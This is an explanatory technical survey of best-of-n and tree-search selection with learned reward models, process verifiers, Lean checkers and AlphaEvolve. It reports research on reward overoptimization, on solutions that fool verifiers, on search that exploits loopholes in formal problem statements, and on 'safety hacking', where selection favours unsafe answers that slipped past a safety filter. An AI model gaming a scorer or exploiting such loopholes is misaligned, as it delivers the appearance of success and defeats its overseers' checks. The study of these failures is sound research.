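The factor 1 + n log u is negative for low ranks and positive for high ones, so a small increase in n moves probability from low ranks to high ones. At the peak, the effects of this shift on the true reward cancel. As an invented example, let g(u) = u¹⁰ − u¹⁰⁰⁰, so that the true reward is highest around the top 0.5 percent and drops to zero at the very top. Then R(n) = n/(n + 10) − n/(n + 1000), which peaks at n = 100 with a value of 0.82. R(n) is 0.09 both for a single sample and for the best of 10,000.

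The algorithm *HedgeTune* solves this condition numerically. A developer collects answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and runs the program to find the n at which the integral is zero. HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. In *soft best-of-n*, software draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). When λ is zero, all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the method is effectively ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore weaken the selection by lowering λ, without changing n.

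The other variant, *best-of-Poisson*, is new in this work. For each prompt, software draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In theory, reweighting every possible output by an exponential function of its score would give the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but nobody can compute that for all possible texts. When proxy scores are evenly distributed, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than this optimum to reach the same proxy reward. It can make an answer at most μ + 1 times as likely, which is also the average number of samples, so the n-fold bound still holds with that average in place of n. Best-of-Poisson does not correct the proxy, and it showed the same rise and fall in the experiments.

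In a synthetic test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward everywhere except at the top of the ranking, where higher proxy scores went with lower true rewards. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5 percent of answers, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n from around n = 50. A more realistic test used a gold reward model, trained proxies with 44 million parameters, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When selecting by the proxy made the gold reward rise and then fall as n grew, the tuned methods kept it near its peak. When selecting by the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

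HedgeTune's main weakness is that it needs samples of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once with a more expensive reward model or a language model acting as judge. The chosen n is then best only by that model's scores, and problems the model misses do not affect the choice. A calibration set of a few thousand answers also contains almost no information about failures that occur once in a million answers.

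### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

Weaker selection also puts a tighter limit on how wrong the proxy can be, on average, about the answers it selects. Let e be the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, and let C be the average, over ordinary answers, of the squared ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability before selection. The expected size of the proxy's error on selected answers is then at most √C × e. C, a measure of *coverage*, equals 1 if selection changes nothing and grows as selection concentrates on fewer answers.

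A divergence bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that C is at most n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, or roughly n/2. The best of 200 can therefore have about ten times the ordinary error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that such growth is possible in the worst case by constructing problems in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17 × √n × e. The paper's remedy penalizes large values of C, which keeps the selected answers close to the model's ordinary ones.

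Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this remedy is too conservative. It stops quality from falling as N grows but struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. (Block worked on both papers.) They attribute this to the remedy discouraging all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones. Their alternative, *caution*, estimates how unreliable the reward model is likely to be on each answer.

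The method borrows a trick from reinforcement learning, where researchers reward a system for exploring situations in which a small network makes bad predictions. Caution reverses the sign. A developer first has the language model write ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on those answers. It should predict well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones. When the software chooses among N candidates, it uses the score

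cautious score = proxy score − λ × prediction error

and returns the answer with the highest result. This is still best-of-N, with a different scorer, so the n-fold bound is unchanged.

The main test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent, first at its best N and then at N = 512.

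| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, selecting with caution beat the reward model's best accuracy. Accuracy fell only 1.5 points by N = 512, compared with nearly 8 without caution. The paper's text says accuracy improves steadily with N, but its table shows this small drop. The result is still good, and caution adds little computation to scoring.

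The other two rows are less encouraging. The small network was trained only on GSM8K answers, and on both of the other sets the software did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar-looking answer. Caution helped there mostly by reducing the influence of a bad reward model. A developer who doesn't know whether a reward model suits a new task would not know how large to make λ.

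In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem at or near the top of 1,000 answers, even though the solution contained an error and lacked the final line that the prompt required. The caution penalty moved it down to 996th place. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from choosing answers in the requested format, and that part of the gain may not carry over to tasks without a fixed format.

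Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's activations more accurately but gave slightly worse results, probably because they could also predict the activations for unfamiliar answers. Networks trained to predict random features instead of those activations did much worse, with a final accuracy of at most 74.9 percent.

### How much selection the data can support

Hedging and caution take the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues instead ask how much selection a proxy can support if it learned from M comparisons. Their model has a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these answers is suitable for any given prompt. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain over the original policy satisfies

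gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K holds even when the rewards are known perfectly. For every positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). This is the same square-root growth that Gao and colleagues measured in the early part of their curves.

The part with M comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of those answers stays at the average. A policy can do no better than choose the best answer in the comparisons, and the largest of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

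Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the ceiling on the gain. With p = 1, the values are:

| Comparisons M | Supported divergence, in nats | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.21 | 4.94σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.51 | 5.39σ |

A thousandfold increase in data, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, multiplies the supported divergence by 1.91 and the ceiling by only 1.38. Because KL divergence is logarithmic in n for best-of-n, the supported number of samples still grows a thousandfold. By the best-of-n formula, 7.60 nats corresponds to about 5,400 samples and 14.51 nats to about 5.4 million, though the extra samples don't improve the answer much.

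The result is sensitive to p. If only one answer in a thousand suits a prompt, the supported divergence rises nearly sevenfold over the same range of data, from 1.10 to 7.60 nats. Nobody can look up p for a real system. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a rough proxy for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

They also prove a lower bound of the same form. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and learn their full order. For large budgets, choosing from these answers gives a gain close to σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. Noisy comparisons don't change the form of the law, but more data is needed before the law becomes accurate.

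To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers each. For each proxy, they then found the n that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. This peak score grew roughly as √(log M). Across proxy sizes, selection methods and clean or noisy labels, the fit explained 94.7 to 99.2 percent of the variation.

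The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, log M fit that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when labels were clean. The true rewards in these experiments weren't normally distributed, so the law seems to hold despite at least that departure from the theory.

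However, the formula isn't a reliable way to choose n, because it gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict the divergence at which a particular proxy's true reward will start to fall. The reported fits cover only the height of the peak. With p = 1 and the 90,000 comparisons used in the 2022 experiments, the formula would allow a divergence of 12.1 nats, but the true reward from best-of-n with the weaker proxies peaked before 10 nats.

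### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems remove any answer that a safety model, separate from the reward model, classifies as unsafe, and then apply best-of-n to the rest. For the refund email, a filter could reject drafts with false claims before the reward model chooses the most persuasive. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that best-of-n can favour unsafe answers that the filter failed to remove.

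*Safety hacking* occurs when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. Both contamination and amplification contribute to it. *Contamination* is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and *amplification* is the further increase in that share when the reward model selects among them. Amplification can occur, for example, because a persuasive lie that fools the filter may also get an exceptionally high reward score.

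For a score threshold t, let A(t) be the probability that one sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If there are thresholds t_N for which

N × A(t_N) → 0 and N × B(t_N) → ∞

as N grows, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1. In other words, there must be a score so high that N samples will almost certainly include no safe answer above it but will include an unsafe one.

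In the simplest case, no safe answer can score above a certain level, and each sampled answer has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, passing the filter and scoring above that level. With N samples, the system then returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The n-fold bound allows this because at N = 100 it only limits the probability to 100 × 0.01 = 1.

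The filter's average accuracy does little to rule out safety hacking, because the risk depends on which kind of answer gets the very highest scores. Wachi and colleagues construct examples in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small, but a few times 1/ε samples are still enough to make safety hacking likely, where ε is the probability of the unsafe answer.

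In a small simulation, each sample had a 39 percent chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60 percent chance of being rejected. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for unsafe answers that passed as for safe ones. Safety hacking rose from 2.3 percent at N = 1 to 99.96 percent at N = 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the safety hacking rate near its starting point, so drawing more samples was not enough by itself to cause the failure.

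With real language models, the effect was much smaller. The researchers drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 714 prompts that asked for harmful content or tried to get around refusals. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier decided which were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, safety hacking rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 percent on the same answers and filter decisions.

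The difference came almost entirely from the ranking. At N = 256, the system had no safe answer in 1.6 percent of cases under either reward model. In a further 11.7 percent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 percent with Skywork, safe answers were available but an unsafe one scored highest. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but not that failure is nearly certain at practical sample sizes. The classifier used to judge safety also makes errors.

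Coverage control can limit the amplification. Let κ be the unsafe share among all answers that pass the filter, and let C be the coverage measure from above, now relative to those answers. Then

unsafe share after selection ≤ κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

If C is 1, selection changes nothing and the unsafe share stays at κ. With κ = 1 percent and C = 5, the unsafe share cannot exceed about 21 percent, however many samples are drawn. This bound is loose, but plain best-of-n has no such limit.

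Wachi and colleagues enforce the limit with *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which adapts the coverage penalty from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. The method first clips the reward scores to a fixed range, so that an enormous score can't dominate the selection. It then weights each answer that passed the filter in proportion to how far its score lies above a cutoff, gives answers below the cutoff zero weight, and draws one answer at random by these weights. C can be at most 1 + (width of the score range)/β, where β is a constant set by the developer, and a larger β makes the selection gentler.

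This method cannot remove the contamination because it has no information about which answers the filter wrongly let through, so it can still favour an unsafe answer with a high score. It also isn't always safer than plain best-of-n. With Skywork, whose ranking happened to favour safe answers, the pessimistic method returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for best-of-256, because it made less use of that ranking. A better filter would reduce κ, and a reward model that doesn't give its highest scores to unsafe answers would reduce the amplification.

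These proofs assume that the samples are independent and that the software filters them once before ranking them. They don't cover tree search, self-refinement or agents, where earlier scores influence what the model generates next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such systems could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

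## Step-by-step search with learned checkers in mathematics

School mathematics was an early test of selection with a learned verifier, because software can immediately check whether the selected solution has the right answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problems for this purpose in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each of the 8,500 problems takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve them all, but language models of the time often failed because one mistake usually ruins the rest of a solution.

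The OpenAI team trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, to imitate people's written solutions to 7,500 of the problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and software labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the software selected the one the verifier scored highest.

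With 6 billion parameters in each model, this system slightly beat single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The researchers describe the gain as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model, assuming computation is proportional to the number of parameters.

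Accuracy rose with the number of solutions the generator wrote per problem, up to 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which a larger search is more likely to find. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with a gold reward model, but in Cobbe's experiment the true reward was whether the answer was correct, so errors in a gold model can't explain the pattern.

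Results improved when the software took a vote among the highest-scoring solutions and returned the answer that most of them reached. With 100 solutions, counting the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 it was best to count about 30. A wrong solution with an extremely high score can top a plain ranking by itself, but its answer wins a vote only if other top solutions share it.

Solutions with faulty reasoning were also labeled correct if they reached the right number, so the verifier learned partly from bad arguments marked as good. Cobbe and colleagues also found that pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking the argument thoroughly.

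### Searching a tree of partial solutions

The GSM8K verifier scored solutions after every token, and it eventually did better than a version that scored only complete solutions. Scores for unfinished solutions also allow another kind of search, in which software drops a bad solution early and uses the computation for a better one.

A *process reward model* is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution. People can label the steps for its training, but this is expensive. A common alternative is to let the language model finish many partial solutions and train the verifier to predict whether the model will reach the right answer (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, 2025). A partial solution from which the model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts should score about 0.7.

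Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) treats problem solving as a search through a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. In the original method, the language model that proposes the steps also evaluates them. Later systems often use a separate process reward model to evaluate the steps.

*Beam search* is one of the simplest ways to search such a tree. Suppose the problem is to work out how much money a baker has left after selling 3 trays of 12 rolls at 0.50 euros a roll and paying 4 euros for flour. At each step, the software keeps the two best-scoring partial solutions, so the beam width is two. The scores in this example are invented.

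| Step | Continues from | Proposed line | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | 3 × 12 = 36 rolls | 0.90 | kept |
| 1 | the question | 12 × 0.50 = 6 euros a tray | 0.80 | kept |
| 1 | the question | 3 + 12 = 15 rolls | 0.30 | dropped |
| 2 | 36 rolls | 36 × 0.50 = 18 euros | 0.95 | kept |
| 2 | 36 rolls | 36 − 4 = 32 rolls | 0.10 | dropped |
| 2 | 6 euros a tray | 3 × 6 = 18 euros | 0.90 | kept |
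| 2 | 6 euros a tray | 6 − 4 = 2 euros a tray | 0.40 | dropped |
| 3 | 18 euros, first path | 18 − 4 = 14 euros | 0.97 | returned |
| 3 | 18 euros, first path | 18 + 4 = 22 euros | 0.05 | dropped |
| 3 | 18 euros, second path | 18 − 4 = 14 euros | 0.96 | dropped |
| 3 | 18 euros, second path | 18 − 12 = 6 euros | 0.30 | dropped |

At each step, the model proposes lines, the process reward model scores them, and the software expands only the two best-scoring paths. A width of one gives *greedy search*, which keeps only the highest-scoring line. If the scorer had mistakenly given "15 rolls" a score of 0.95, greedy search would have continued from there. Even if the remaining arithmetic were correct, it would have reached the wrong answer of 3.50 euros, because beam search never returns to a line it has dropped.

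*Monte Carlo tree search*, a method from computer Go, can return to neglected branches. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe its four phases. The software walks down the tree to a promising node, adds new steps there, lets the model play one of them out to a finished solution, and uses the result to update the averages of all nodes on the path. On the way down, it picks the step with the highest value of

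average result + c × √(log N / m)

where N is the number of visits to the current node, m is how often the search has tried this step, and c is a constant. The second term favours steps with few attempts. Suppose c is 1 and a node has had 12 visits. A step with an average of 0.6 over 10 attempts gets a value of 1.10, while a step with an average of 0.5 over 2 attempts gets 1.61, so the software tries the second one next.

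Wei and colleagues describe all such methods as a second optimization, separate from training, that looks for the highest-scoring solution to a single problem.

### Why selection at every step is so much stronger

Take one particular solution with T steps, and let p_t be the probability that the model writes step t after writing the earlier ones. A single sample is this solution with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Now suppose greedy search draws n candidates for each step. By the n-fold bound, it chooses the right continuation with a probability of at most n × p_t, so it returns the whole solution with a probability of at most

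(n p₁) × (n p₂) × … × (n p_T) = nᵀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

With eight candidates per step (n = 8) and ten steps per solution (T = 10), step-by-step search samples 80 steps and can make a solution up to 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) times as likely. The same 80 steps make up eight complete solutions, and best-of-8 can make a solution at most eight times as likely. Sampling 80 complete solutions takes 800 steps and raises that limit only to 80 times.

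The actual factor is smaller when the model already writes the steps often, because no probability can exceed 1. If the model writes each of ten correct steps half the time, one sample in 1,024 is entirely correct. Greedy search with eight candidates per step and a perfect scorer finds the solution 96 percent of the time, while 80 complete samples contain it only 7.5 percent of the time. This higher success rate is the main attraction of stepwise search. Rohatgi and colleagues explain it in terms of coverage, the factor by which selection must raise a probability. That factor may be no more than 2 for each step, even when it is 2 to the power of the text's length for the whole text.

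The scorer can also make a bad solution more likely by the same amount. If the model writes each of ten steps only once in 20 times, the complete sequence appears about once in ten trillion samples. A scorer that always ranks those steps highest makes it appear about once in 54,000 searches. Best-of-n can increase harm at most n-fold, but search over T steps can increase it up to nᵀ-fold, a limit that offers no protection for long solutions.

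Step-by-step search can also produce a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, because the divergence adds up over the steps. Greedy search with eight candidates at each of ten steps can reach 12.0 nats, ten times the value for best-of-8. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 460,000 complete samples to reach the same divergence, several times the largest number in the OpenAI experiments of 2022.

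### How well stepwise search works in practice

Despite its theoretical advantage, stepwise search has often done no better than best-of-n. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a process reward model designed for it.

| Method | Mean accuracy in percent |
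|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but they generated far more tokens. Greedy search was significantly worse, and raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. Greedy best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree, did very badly and finished fewer solutions than the other methods.

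At least one of the generator's eight solutions was correct on 79.8 percent of problems, so the generator was not the limiting factor. A perfect scorer would have gained seven points by choosing among those solutions, without any tree search. The process reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 could rely on the last score, but beam search also needs good early scores, which were the least reliable, and pruning mistakes do the most damage early on.

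Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one scorer. Joo and Klabjan (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, using two small generators on four benchmarks with 16 or 64 parallel solutions. Beam search with a process reward model beat best-of-n in five of the 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in nine. Many of these differences are small, and the two hardest benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

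Beam search looks much better in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), which tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam of width k kept k paths and tried k continuations of each, so width 4 gave 16 candidates per step. The researchers compared a process reward model with an alternative that needs less compute, *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. With perplexity, the search favored the most predictable path.

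| Model | Perplexity, width 1 to width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 to width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 to 71.4 | 71.7 to 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 to 54.3 | 59.2 to 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 to 38.5 | 42.3 to 51.2 |

The model and the search algorithm were the same in both columns, so the difference in results came from the scorer. These gains are consistent with the other two studies. At width 1 the software takes a single sample without selecting, and Dalal and colleagues did not test best-of-n with the same scorer. Stepwise search can beat a single sample and still do no better than best-of-n with similar compute.

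How the process reward model is trained also affects search results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports beam searches that kept four paths and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations and the larger of two scorers, a model trained on both step labels and final outcomes beat one trained only on outcomes by 4.9 percent on both test sets. A third model, trained on pseudo-labels, did much worse, and its results were less consistent as the number of continuations changed.

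### How scoring errors derail a search

Dalal and colleagues explain the danger of a wide beam by an *overestimation bias*. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and its true quality is Δ higher than that of the others. Every score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, but the best of the n − 1 incorrect ones gets the largest of n − 1 draws, which for large n is about

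σ √(2 log(n − 1))

on average. Once this bonus exceeds Δ, the best incorrect candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. That happens when n is greater than

1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

The limit is fewer than three candidates if the quality gap equals the noise, 8 if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. For small pools, the approximation sets the limit too low because it overstates the bonus. The best of 15 draws has an average bonus of about 1.7σ, while the formula gives 2.3σ.

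Dalal and colleagues conclude that a search beyond this limit should do worse than a single sample, but this doesn't follow from their model. If one of 16 candidates is correct, a random pick finds it 6 percent of the time. When the noise has the same distribution for all candidates, picking the highest score always does better than that, however small the quality gap. As in the 2022 experiments, noise of this kind can weaken the benefit of selection but can't reverse it. Llama's drop of more than five points with perplexity must have another cause, probably that perplexity systematically gives better scores to predictable but wrong steps. The predicted decline with a process reward model remains untested, since the experiments used no beam wider than 4. At that width, a single subject took about a week on one graphics processor.

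In the logs, perplexity separated the candidates only weakly. In high-school biology, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44 percent of 2,770 selections. In one of these, the software dropped the path to the correct answer because its score was 0.009 lower. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such narrow margins in a small trial before running a wider search.

Joo and Klabjan study how such errors build up over many steps. They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Suppose greedy search has v viable and h hopeless candidates, and a viable one scores g standard deviations of noise higher on average. For any number a, the probability that the search chooses a hopeless candidate is at least

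Φ(a)ᵛ × [1 − Φ(a + g)ʰ]

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below a. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has noise above a. The second is the probability that at least one hopeless candidate has enough noise to beat them all.

By this formula, a search with the same scorer is more likely to fail when the generator is weak. With g equal to 1 and six viable candidates out of eight, the best choice of a gives a failure probability of at least 1.7 percent. With only one viable candidate, it is at least 35 percent, because any of the seven others could mistakenly score highly and only one viable candidate competes with them. Over ten such steps, the search stays viable at most 84 percent of the time in the first case and 1.3 percent in the second. A wider beam helps, since several hopeless candidates must then score highly at the same step for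 the search to fail, but the risk still accumulates.

The theorem gives a minimum rate of failure. It doesn't show that stepwise search is worse than best-of-n with a weak generator, and the paper's results are mixed on this. Phi was much weaker than Qwen on three of the four benchmarks, yet with 64 parallel solutions, beam search beat best-of-n on all four with Phi and on none with Qwen. Joo and Klabjan's model also allows for systematic bias in the scorer, and a bias towards hopeless candidates could make selection worse than chance.

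A search can also prune by the model's own probabilities and use a reward model only to score the finished solutions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a constructed case, such a search loses the correct answer at least half the time even with C²/16 samples per step, where C is 1 divided by the probability of the right next token. With C = 50, that is 156 samples, and the right token would appear among them about three times. The search can still fail because rare tokens that turn up in a finite sample look more probable than they are, and together they can crowd the right one out of the beam.

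Removing tokens that appear too rarely makes the required number grow almost in proportion to C instead of C². This guarantee assumes that the correct solution is more probable, at every length, than any other text the model could write. He and colleagues give an example where this condition fails and a beam of width one loses the correct solution at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. The condition is unlikely to hold for problems where the model usually makes a common mistake, and Llama's results with perplexity suggest that such problems matter in practice.

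### Diversity and backtracking

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, keeps a varied set of paths. Similar partial solutions tend to receive similar scoring errors, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. Their software chooses the set with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of paths in the set, including each path with itself, and B reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Two identical paths have a similarity sum of 4, and two unrelated ones have a sum of 2. With B = 0.5, two near-copies that score 0.9 each are worth 0.80 together. An unrelated pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 is worth 0.89, so the software keeps that pair.

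Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 comparisons and added less than 1 percent to the running time. The paper reports average relative improvements of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary beam search, but large relative gains on the hardest benchmarks, where few answers were correct, raise these averages. On MATH-500, the larger set of difficult problems, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy, while maximin search lost only 1.4 percent.

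Diversity makes the search less likely to drop every viable path, but it does not restore dropped paths. Rohatgi and colleagues let the search erase steps, and they first show how small errors add up when it can't. Suppose a model writes long strings of a, b and c, and the task is to avoid c. A fair method would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every string that ends in a by 10 percent, the method chooses a 52.4 percent of the time. This bias hardly matters for one letter, but over 1,000 letters it produces about 24 extra a's, which is 1.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance.

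Their algorithm, VGB, walks around the tree at random. From a partial text, it moves to a longer one with a probability proportional to

probability of the next step under the model × score of the longer text

and moves back to the previous text with a probability proportional to the current text's score. (Half the time it stays where it is, for technical reasons.) If the scorer overrates a partial text, the walk enters it too often but also leaves it backwards too often. These two effects balance. In the long run, how often the walk visits a finished text depends only on the model's probability for that text and the final check, so errors along the way affect the time needed but not the final distribution.

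This requires an exact check of finished texts and a limit on the error in the intermediate scores. The time to produce a finished text grows roughly with the cube of its length, or the square in an improved version. If the final check is only a learned estimate, VGB has a weaker guarantee and can't fully correct the errors.

With a pass-or-fail check, VGB is also meant to return passing texts in the proportions in which the model would ordinarily write them, whereas beam search looks for the highest-scoring text. A strange text that passes stays as rare, relative to other passing texts, as it was before. This removes much of the pressure towards extreme outputs, though a faulty check can still let a wrong text through.

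The experiments used small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and writing English sentences without the letter e. On the Python task, VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better than a method without backtracking, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2, and the two were about equal on the variety of test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues did not test VGB on mathematics, and most of its benefits came with extra computation.

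### Formal proof checkers

Mathematics also has a check that search can't exploit in this way. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and a small piece of software checks that every step follows from the rules. If it accepts the proof, the statement is true as written, barring an unlikely bug in the checker. Faulty reasoning can't pass by luck, as it could with the GSM8K labels.

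AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with tree search and writes its proofs in Lean. It proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Learned estimates guide its search and, like the scores of a process reward model, they can be wrong. A bad estimate can waste time or make the search miss a proof. But Lean checks the result, so a bad estimate can't make the system return a false proof, and the nᵀ factor is almost entirely a benefit for such a system.

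The remaining weak point is the formal problem statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them, and Lean can't check whether a translation means the same as the original. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a claim that a difference is never negative has a trivial proof that doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction.

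Other translation errors let the search succeed without solving the intended problem. Suppose someone mistakenly assumes that two positive real numbers have a sum of 1 and a product of 1. Positive numbers that sum to 1 have a product of at most 1/4, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it. A problem may also ask for all numbers with a certain property. If the translation only asks for a set equal to the set of those numbers, the search can restate the set's definition as its answer without working out which numbers the set contains.

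These are loopholes, like the aunt's 80 euros in the refund example, and a stronger search is more likely to find them because the unintended proof is often much shorter than the real one. They are easier to guard against than errors in a learned scorer because a person has to read only the statement, which may be a few lines long, and can leave the thousands of lines of proof to the checker. Software can help by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions before the main search begins.

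## AlphaEvolve: evolutionary search with an automatic scorer

Lean can only accept or reject a proof. In many open problems in mathematics, the goal is instead to find an object that does as well as possible by some measure, such as an arrangement of spheres that touch a central one, and ordinary code can compute its score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for such objects. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a scoring function written by people determines which versions are kept.

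### How the loop works

A user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the task and a scoring function, called the *evaluator*. In the loop that *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes, the software puts some of the better-scoring programs found so far in a prompt, along with any advice from the user. A language model proposes changed versions. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high-scoring ones go into later prompts. The model's weights don't change during a run, so all the progress is in the pool of programs.

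Suppose the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. The evaluator counts the links and subtracts a penalty for triangles and four-link loops. The model edits a program that generates networks, rather than editing a network directly, because short programs can describe many of the best networks.

A call to a language model takes far more compute than scoring a network, so the researchers usually evolved programs that search for an object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of scored objects.

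The evaluator sets the system's objective. If a user rewrote the evaluator to reward triangles, the same model in the same loop would end up producing networks full of them. The user would normally change the prompt too, but only the evaluator determines which candidates survive. Each round also starts from the winners of earlier rounds, so selection compounds as it does in step-by-step search. The n-fold bound therefore doesn't cover a whole run.

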